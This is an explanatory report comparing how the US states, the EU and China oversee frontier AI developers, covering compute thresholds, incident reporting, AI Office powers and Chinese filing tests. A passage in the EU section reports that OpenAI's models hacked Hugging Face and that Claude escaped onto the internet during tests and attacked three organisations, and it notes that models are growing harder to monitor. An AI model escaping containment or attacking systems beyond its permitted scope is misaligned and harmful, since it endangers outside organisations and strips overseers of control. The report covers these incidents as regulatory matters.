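# Oversight of AI development outside the United States

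## What does it mean to monitor AI development in another country?

Monitoring AI development in another country means finding out who is building the most capable AI models there, what those models can do, and what precautions the developers take. Some of this information comes from laws that require companies to publish documents or report accidents. The rest comes from testing models that foreign companies have released, reviewing export licences for chips, and estimating how much computing power companies own. China gets most of the attention because its companies build the strongest models outside the United States, but the same questions apply to developers in Europe, Canada, South Korea and the Gulf. California enacted the first American statute on the most capable models only in September 2025, and Congress has yet to pass one.

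### Models, weights and training compute

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights or parameters. A training run is the computation that produces them. The developer feeds in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), the model predicts each next token, and the training software adjusts the weights to make later predictions slightly better. After the run, anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Some developers let anyone download the weights, and these models are called open-weight. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model.

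A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. That definition serves well enough in conversation and badly in a statute, because the frontier moves and nobody can measure a model's capability before the model exists. Lawmakers have mostly settled on a stand-in, training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Developers can estimate in advance where a planned model will fall, using a rule of thumb:

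C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about 4 more. N counts only active parameters because many recent models use only a fraction of their weights on any one token, and the rest require no computation for that token.

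Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters (10^11) and is trained on 40 trillion tokens (4 × 10^13). The rule gives 6 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^13 = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than twice the European Union's threshold of 10^25 but less than a quarter of the 10^26 that American state laws use, so the same model can be subject to special duties in the EU but not in California. If a chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and the developer gets 40% of that in practice, ten thousand such chips would finish the run in about 69 days.

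The rule covers only the main training run, while California also counts the computing a developer spends on later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. An observer abroad also seldom has both of the rule's inputs. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, but outsiders can't count the training tokens unless the developer publishes the number. Compute is also an imperfect guide to capability, since better methods, or distillation (training on the outputs of a stronger model), can produce a more capable model with the same amount of compute. California's legislators seem to have recognized at least part of the problem. Their law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a state department to recommend updates to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and to consider whether people other than the developer can verify who falls under them.

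### Who develops frontier AI outside the United States

China has the largest group of AI developers outside the United States, with Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent among the big technology companies and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai among the specialised labs. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that scored near the top on coding and agentic tasks (Hogue-Spears, 2026, *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*). The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere. The main developers in South Korea are LG, Naver and SK Telecom. In the United Arab Emirates they are the Technology Innovation Institute and G42, and in Saudi Arabia the main one is Humain. The United Kingdom is harder to classify because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American parent.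 A company like that can have its researchers in one country, its data centres in another and its legal home in a third.

### Supervising, regulating and watching

People use the word "monitoring" for three activities that rest on different powers and deliver the information to different people.

A government can demand documents from AI developers on its own soil, fine them, and protect employees who report dangers. California has these powers over OpenAI and Anthropic, and China has them over Alibaba and Moonshot. Hogue-Spears describes a Chinese rule, in force since August 2023, that requires a company to complete a government security assessment and file its algorithm before launching a public AI service that could sway opinion or mobilise people. The company files this information with the Chinese regulator, and other governments learn of it only if Beijing publishes it or passes it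 on.

Governments also regulate foreign firms that sell in their markets, as the EU does through its AI Act. New York's law covers frontier models that are developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that the location of a company's headquarters does not by itself determine whether the law applies. It is less clear whether an American state could enforce such duties against a Chinese developer in practice. Laws of this type also give regulators little power over a foreign lab that trains a model at home and keeps it for its own use, because the lab is not selling anything in their market.

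Monitoring can also mean watching a rival's programme over which one has no authority. The rival doesn't have to answer questions, so the evidence is indirect, as with American chip licences. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes licence records that a House committee chair released in November. They show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. If Alibaba's 75,000 performed like the chips in the example above, they could complete that training run in a little over nine days. None of the approved chips had shipped as of May, however, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping the chip model in question to China. The licences are useful because they give an upper limit on new capacity, but they don't show what Alibaba trains.

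Confusing a government's oversight of its own AI companies with outsiders' ability to monitor them leads to bad arguments. China regulates its AI companies, but that does not establish whether Washington would notice a dangerous training run in Hangzhou. Even if outsiders cannot check what Chinese labs do, someone else may be checking. It helps to ask who ends up with the information under any given rule.

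### The American yardstick

American debates about foreign AI often focus on whether developers abroad face "comparable requirements". As of December 2026, the American requirements are three state laws, only one of which is in force, and a voluntary federal arrangement.

The state laws share most of their wording. All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and they put heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. All three target catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime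 without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators in them. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their own use of their models, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a foreign intelligence service could copy an American model without triggering a report under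 that clause.

SB 53 is meant to address a dilemma for lawmakers. If they act early, they may lock in bad rules, but if they wait, the public may be harmed. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), explains the law as a way to gather evidence in the meantime. Companies design and disclose their own precautions, and public bodies check the claims. The report argues that the checking needs work, and that California should build its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The state has begun this work. In September 2026 it passed two laws on who may audit AI systems, though neither requires developers to undergo an audit (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, 2026). On November 18 it published recommendations for further legislation,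 including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026).

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) closely follows California's law, with a few differences. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe one has occurred. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of its identity, owners and contacts, and renewing it at least every two years. The act has no section on whistleblowers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the registration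 portal is already open and that the state has set up a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced systems and help review companies' frameworks.

Illinois went furthest on outside checking with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Most provisions take effect on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit requirements start later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives January 1, 2028 for the audit, which large developers must then commission every year from an independent third party. Under the engrossed bill, an earlier text than the signed act, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, sees unredacted documents, and writes a report that the developer must publish with redactions (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence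 Safety Measures Act*). The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework, but does not test whether the model is dangerous.

The US federal government only requests early access to AI models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, directed agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". A classified test of hacking ability, rather than a compute threshold, determines which models qualify. The order's terms may not be read as a licensing requirement. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

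In practice, the government has been more forceful than the text suggests. According to Hogue-Spears, the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to bar all foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide. The controls lasted 18 days. Later that month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Federal officials can therefore hold up an American model when they want to, but no standing rule sets out what a developer must tell them.

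An executive order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Congress may be moving in the other direction. Lau and colleagues cite a report that one House bill, the FRONTIER Act, is being reworked to override only state laws that are weaker than the bill.

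### Six tests

These texts suggest six questions to ask about any other country's rules. Must the developer publish a safety framework? Must it notify a government of its models or their risks before anything goes wrong? Must it report serious incidents? Does someone outside the company test the model or audit the company? Does the law protect employees who report a danger? Is there a penalty for failing to comply? The American rules differ on these questions more than their shared wording suggests.

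| Test | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Federal order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 | Starts January 1, 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Voluntary |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | No |
| Notice to government | Regular summaries of internal-use risks | The same, plus registration | The same, plus registration | Optional early access |
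| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | No |
| Outside testing or audit | Disclosure of any outside evaluation | Disclosure of any outside evaluation | Yearly compliance audit, from 2028 | Optional government testing |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | None |

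A published framework is the most natural place to start a comparison. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus forming around published frameworks, both in these three laws and in other states' bills. But the tests measure disclosure, and a country can be strict in ways they miss. For example, China requires a security assessment before launch, which has no equivalent in any of the three state laws, but the assessment would not count as a published framework.

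None of the three state laws used here for comparison expressly requires a developer to announce that it has begun a training run or to report how much compute the run used. New York's regulator could ask for this information, since it is allowed to add to what the registration form requires. For now, a foreign government with rules identical to California's would often first learn of a new model when the developer released it or submitted a summary of the risks from using it internally.

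## What must AI companies show the European Union?

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer their models in the EU to disclose more about training runs and compute than the American state laws do. A company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, often before training has finished. It must also record the compute used in documents that the Commission can demand. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, must keep trade secrets confidential, so other governments and the public learn much less than it does.

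The duties fall on the "provider" of a model, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market, wherever that company is based. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the ways of entering the market, including an API (an interface through which other software can use the model), a download, a cloud service and an app with the model inside. Internal use also counts if it is essential to a product or service the company provides to others. A Chinese lab that lets Europeans download its weights therefore appears to be a provider, even if it has no office or paying customer in the EU. The Act has exemptions for military and research work.

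### The threshold and the two-week notice

The most important legal category is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 51*, a model belongs to this category if it has "high impact capabilities", and any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them. The count is cumulative, so a developer can't lower it by splitting one long training run into several. The Commission must amend the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient chips make it outdated, and can do so through secondary legislation, without reopening the whole Act.

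*Article 52* gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the threshold, or once "it becomes known that it will be met". The second trigger can make the deadline much earlier. The example model from earlier, with its 69-day training run, passes 10^25 FLOP after about 29 days. A developer that waited until then and took the full two weeks would notify the Commission on day 43, with most of the run complete. But the developer could work out the total when it booked the chips. The lawmakers had this in mind, as the Act's explanatory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, refers to the considerable planning that training takes and to companies allocating compute in advance. On that reading, the Commission could receive notice before the run begins. The article doesn't define when something "becomes known", though, so a company whose plans keep changing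 has some room to argue about when that happened.

When a provider notifies the Commission about a model, it can argue that the model's specific characteristics keep it from posing systemic risk despite its compute. The burden of proof is on the provider. If the Commission rejects the arguments as insufficient, the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

The Commission may also designate a model that the provider should have reported but didn't. It may do the same for a model below 10^25 FLOP with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. This lets it cover distilled models that stay under the threshold. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it is designated. A provider that disagrees with such a designation may ask for a reassessment after six months,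 but must give new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the category and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets.

This still depends heavily on companies counting honestly. If a company doesn't report a closed model, the AI Office would need a tip-off or an outside estimate to learn that there was a model to designate.

### The documents behind a model

*Article 53* requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, whether or not the model reaches the threshold. The documentation describes the training process, the testing and the results of evaluations. Annex XI of the Act adds the compute used, the training time and the energy consumed. The AI Office sees this material only if it asks. The provider must also give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law,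 and publish a summary of the content used for training, which is the only one of these documents that Article 53 requires it to make public.

A developer can skip the technical documentation and the information for other companies if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage. This exception does not cover models that pose systemic risk, so large open-weight models from China are subject to the same duties as closed American ones if they pass the threshold or the Commission designates them.

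activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, a copy of that part of the Act, lists four further duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, sale or use. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

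These risks cover more than the "catastrophic risk" in the American state laws. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A model could pose either of the last two risks without injuring anyone.

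Under Article 54, companies outside the EU must also give a written mandate to an authorised representative established in the EU before putting a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its documentation, keeps a copy for ten years, and answers the AI Office on the provider's behalf. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. Open-source developers need no representative unless their model poses systemic risk.

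The duties have applied since August 2, 2025 to models released on or after that date. Providers of older models generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply, as Wilson Sonsini explains. For now, a company can therefore lawfully keep offering some earlier models without the full set of documents.

### How the Code of Practice works

The requirement to "assess and mitigate systemic risks" leaves companies a lot to interpret. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice translates the duties into specific steps. The European Commission (2025) presents it in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Most of the relevant providers have signed the code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

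Under the July 2025 version of the Safety and Security chapter, a signatory must first write a safety framework that states what level of risk it will accept and what it will do as a model approaches that level. The company must complete the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and no later than two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy.

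For each new model, the company must also write a model report that describes the model, its evaluations and its safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too, and the model report includes their findings. A company can skip outside evaluation if it can show that the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The company must give the AI Office the model report by the time the model goes on the market, but the office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if the company submits an interim version.

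The AI Office does not approve the model at any point in this procedure. A signatory can submit its report and launch the model on the same day, and if officials find a flaw, they will be asking for changes to a product people already use.

The Code also defines "without undue delay" in days. A signatory has two days to make a first report if its model has contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Unlike in California, a company must report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt, and it has five days to do so. The Commission has since issued a template for these reports, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a company does not admit wrongdoing by filing a report.

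California is stricter about publication than the EU. Signatories of the Code give the AI Office the full text of their frameworks and model reports, but they publish only summaries, and only as far as this helps to assess or reduce risk.

A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties and must prove that it meets them through "alternative adequate means of compliance" (*Article 55*), which the Commission assesses. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), signatories can expect more trust, while non-signatories can expect more information requests and demands for more detail. Signing can also reduce a fine, because the Commission has to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount. A non-signatory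 can choose its own method of compliance, but it cannot know beforehand whether officials will accept it.

### Powers in force since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could only discuss these duties with companies, in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It still describes these dialogues as its first choice, but since August 2, 2026 it has been able to use formal powers when dialogue isn't enough.

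The European Commission can demand documents and answers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, a request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, what the company has to supply, the deadline and the possible fines. The company or its representative has to respond. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a request if the panel needs information for its own work.

The AI Office can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Article 92* allows this when the company's answers are not enough to judge whether it complies, or when the AI Office wants to investigate systemic risks. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can request access to the model through an API or by other technical means, "including source code".

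*Article 93* lets the Commission tell a provider to meet its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although the article uses the word "requests", a company that ignores one faces a fine. The Commission can require measures against a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern", so a worrying document alone is not enough. A company can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

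The maximum fine under *Article 101* is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, which include many smaller labs. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet. The same maximum applies to breaking the rules, ignoring a request for information, refusing access to a model and disobeying a corrective measure. The company has a right to respond to preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

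Press and legal commentary give two other maximum fines. A Reuters report of October 9, carried by A News, mentions fines of up to 7% of turnover. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that this maximum, with an alternative of €35 million, applies to prohibited practices such as AI "nudification" apps. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for companies that withhold information or access. Article 101 contains no such lower tier, and Mondaq links those figures to Article 99 and to providers of AI systems.

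The distinction between models and systems also affects inspections. An AI system is a finished product, such as a chatbot, and the model is a component inside it. Amendments adopted in July 2026 put the AI Office in charge of systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms. According to Mondaq, the office can inspect the premises of these systems' providers and interview people. Articles 91 to 93, which cover models, include no right to enter a building. The procedures for systems are not yet final. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes an October 12 draft that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

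### The first requests and what followed

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Mondaq's date of Saturday, August 29, is too late because Borak (2026) reported on August 26 that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice president for technology, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) places on that weekend.

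Accounts also differ on which companies received which questions. The Commission has confirmed that more than 30 companies received questions but has not published their names. Mondaq gives that number for the copyright questions alone. Virkkunen's own breakdown fits the total better. In an interview reported by the Polish broadcaster TVN24 in *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, she said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data.

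The safety questions covered security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq. Virkkunen said the Commission had enclosed guidance on carrying out external evaluations. The AI Office used its formal power to send the copyright questions to companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had stayed out of the informal dialogues.

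Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company that receives a simple request about an AI system may leave it unanswered and risks a fine only if it replies with incorrect or misleading information. Article 91 contains no such exception for models, and Article 101 lists failure to comply with a request as grounds for a fine. A model provider would therefore take a considerable risk if it ignored the letter because of its title.

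Virkkunen confirmed in October that the recipients included Chinese companies and that she was assessing the replies. She did not say which companies had answered.

The most serious follow-up concerns two American companies. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had got onto the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Officials told reporters, in an account published by Euronext, that both companies had informed the Commission before going public. In October the Commission asked the companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and security, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically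 harder to monitor.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or possibly January. Its sources are unnamed people familiar with the matter. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

If the case goes ahead, it will show how far the Act applies to a company's internal testing, where the incidents happened. The Act exempts some research, but Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment. Article 55 helps that argument because it covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. If the companies successfully rely on the research exemption, the AI Office will know far less about models in the months before release.

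### Staff, expertise and reach

In May 2026 Christoph said that the AI Office was significantly under-resourced, that its unit for models with systemic risk was small, and that few independent evaluators were qualified to assess frontier models. He cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Virkkunen, replying to a parliamentary question for the Commission, said the AI Office had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Agence Europe reported her reply in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

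The total is close to Pour Demain's target, but it covers all of the AI Office's work. The safety unit is a more relevant comparison, although some staff elsewhere also work on these models. It is about a quarter of the recommended size. Forty people can probably read the replies of ten companies, but it is less clear that they could also evaluate several frontier models a year, prepare a legal case against OpenAI and Anthropic, and help supervise the AI systems that the July amendments added to the office's work.

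The Commission has brought in a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, who supports its work on testing and evaluation. It has also invited bids for technical assistance, including the evaluation of AI agents. In September it was building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), so it could not yet rely on them when its powers took effect. In the interview reported by TVN24, Virkkunen acknowledged that the models are becoming harder to assess and that assessing them well takes talent and time.

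Before August, the Commission could get access to a model only if its developer agreed. In May, KFGO reported that, according to a Commission spokesman, OpenAI had offered access, but talks with Anthropic were not far enough along for him to speculate about it. The Decoder noted that the Commission had not yet decided which EU bodies would use OpenAI's offer. Article 92 now lets the Commission request access and fine developers that refuse, though it still needs people who know what to test.

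Organisations and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, raised a related problem in an open letter that Uuk describes. The most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and the signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including compute figures and evaluation results. This seems to be the more basic weakness, because extra staff would let the AI Office read more model reports, but someone would still have to compare each report with the model or the records of its training run. The AI Office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, which may be a cheaper check than any test environment.

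The Commission holds that the Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, and that its own powers include withdrawing the model. This threat is credible against OpenAI and Google because they have paying customers and offices in the EU. The main constraint on acting against them is political. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects that formal proceedings could raise tensions with Washington.

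A Chinese lab that publishes its weights and has no European subsidiary is in almost the opposite position. It has few American allies to call on, but it also has little that the Commission could take. A fine is hard to collect from a company with no assets in the EU. If the lab has appointed an authorised representative, officials have someone to write to, but the representative cannot hand over a model it does not possess. The Commission could tell the lab to withdraw the model, but this would not remove the copies that Europeans had already downloaded. A lab that wants to sell cloud services to European businesses has much more reason to answer the Commission.

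## What must Chinese AI companies show their own government?

Beijing has much more leverage over Moonshot or Alibaba than the European Commission does. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first submit documents and the chatbot itself to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The company can't lawfully launch the chatbot until the CAC accepts the filing. But the tests are mainly for banned content, and the Chinese texts on weapons or loss of control are mostly advisory. Since October 2026, companies must also register with the commerce ministry before they send certain advanced AI technology abroad. The draft export controls behind this duty use the same 10^26 FLOP threshold as California.

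### Filing a service with the CAC

The filing duty comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, binding Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Services able to sway public opinion must go through a security assessment and filing, and in practice this includes almost any public chatbot. The measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. A lab can therefore train a model, test it and use it for its own research without filing anything under these rules.

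A company that has to file begins by assessing its service against a national standard or paying an outside firm to do so. It then sends the CAC's provincial office an application form, the assessment report, its user agreement, the rules its data labellers followed, its list of blocked keywords and the questions it used for testing. Lawyers who prepare these applications describe fields on the form for the model's architecture, the computing resources used in training, and the source and size of the training data. If that is right, the CAC has at least a rough idea of the training compute behind most Chinese chatbots, but it gets this information shortly before launch, long after the training run has ended.

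Provincial officials check the documents and test the model with their own questions. If they are satisfied, they pass the application to the CAC in Beijing, which reviews it further before issuing a filing number and adding the service to a public list. A business that builds an app on someone else's filed model usually needs only a simpler registration with the provincial office.

The CAC had accepted more than 700 filings by the end of 2025. This number is a poor measure of frontier AI development because it counts services, including many narrow products for customer service, medicine or education.

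After launch, a company that finds its service has produced illegal content must stop the output, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. Officials who inspect a service can require the company to explain where its training data came from, how its staff labelled the data and how the algorithm works. As written, this power resembles the AI Office's power to request information, and the CAC has had it three years longer.

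### What the tests measure

The standard for the self-assessment, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and is based on a technical document from February 2024. The "T" means it is recommended rather than mandatory, but officials judge filings by it, so a company that ignores it has little chance of getting a filing number.

One set of tests covers the training data. The company draws at least 4,000 items at random, and people check them for illegal or harmful content. At least 96% must pass. Software then checks a larger sample, of which at least 98% must pass.

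Another set of requirements covers the model's answers. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and draws at least 300 of them for the test. The model must refuse at least 95% of those. To check that it doesn't refuse everything, the company also tests it on a separate set of harmless questions, many of them about Chinese politics, history and culture, and it may refuse no more than 5%. In a sample of 1,000 ordinary answers, at least 90% must be acceptable.

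The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The group with the strictest requirements covers content that violates "core socialist values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and false information. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations such as theft of trade secrets, harm to other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Western developers test for some of these risks too, but the list doesn't require a company to test whether its model could help someone make a pathogen more transmissible.

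The pass marks also suit content control better than catastrophic risk. A model can answer 15 of 300 forbidden questions and still pass. The regulator can tolerate 15 rude remarks about officials, but one usable protocol for a nerve agent would matter more than the 285 refusals. A refusal test also measures what a model declines to do, while a test for dangerous capabilities tries to find out what it could do if someone removed its refusals. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove them with a modest amount of further training, so a foreign government can learn little from a good refusal score in Beijing about what its own citizens could do with the model.

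The 2024 document told developers to watch for severe risks, namely AI that can deceive people, copy itself, modify itself, or help with malware or with biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for any of these risks.

### Newer texts on severe risks

The fullest official Chinese treatment of these dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, an advisory document that the CAC announced in September 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reproduces the announcement, which describes the framework as a technical document of TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. The framework sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, risks from its use, and indirect effects on society. The risks it lists include the spread of knowledge about nuclear and biochemical weapons, and AI that becomes self-aware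 and escapes human control.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 gives developers much more to do than the first version from 2024. It has more than 30 measures covering the stages of an AI system's life, such as a way to roll back to an earlier version during development, checks on outside tools before deployment, and logs during operation. It also recommends kill switches and shared databases of risks. A company that did all this would have most of what a Californian safety framework contains, but companies don't have to do any of it or tell anyone whether they have.

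The new framework also explores ways of grading risks, and TC260 has continued that work. *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Mok, 2026) describes a draft standard, dated July 15, 2026, with steps for classifying the security of AI applications. TC260 issued the draft for comment, so it is not yet binding.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, is binding and includes the law's first article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It gives ministries a legal basis for later rules but doesn't require developers to test anything. More immediately, the amendments raise fines, to as much as 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for security failures with especially serious consequences.

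Since December 2023, measures from the science ministry and other bodies have required organisations to have a committee review research that carries ethical risks. Some projects also need a second review by outside experts, including algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health. The measures are binding and apply to research and development rather than to launch, which makes them unusual among Chinese AI rules. The categories don't depend on compute or dangerous capabilities, so a very large training run doesn't automatically fall under them.

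China also has a counterpart to the British and American testing institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese research institutions launched in February 2025. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and represents China in discussions with foreign safety institutes. It cannot require companies to hand over models, and the filing system does not depend on it. Geopolitechs expected in 2025 that the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that Beijing promotes, would replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance.

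According to the same commentary, the government has become more cautious about AI legislation. The CAC hasn't hurried to follow its generative AI rules with more binding law, and much of the lively academic debate on AI governance seems to have had limited influence on policy. The regulator stays involved through the committee's technical documents. This may change, but for now severe risks appear mostly in documents that companies don't have to follow.

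### The draft export controls

The commerce ministry has gone further than the CAC in writing dangerous capabilities into a legal text, though for a different purpose. On October 16, 2026, it and the science ministry proposed 40 additions to China's catalogue of technologies whose export the government prohibits or restricts. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. Earlier additions often followed China's industrial strengths. For example, CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) links new entries on battery manufacturing to China's confidence that it leads the world in those technologies.

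The latest proposal has 23 entries on AI. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a commentary by a Beijing law firm, counts six as prohibited and 17 as restricted. The prohibited entries, as Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) summarises them, include:

- models provided as services after training on China's "core data", the most sensitive legal category of data;
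- high-performance agents for defence, critical infrastructure or core government systems;
- AI that generates malicious code and adapts it to avoid detection, if it meets certain thresholds and could attack such systems.

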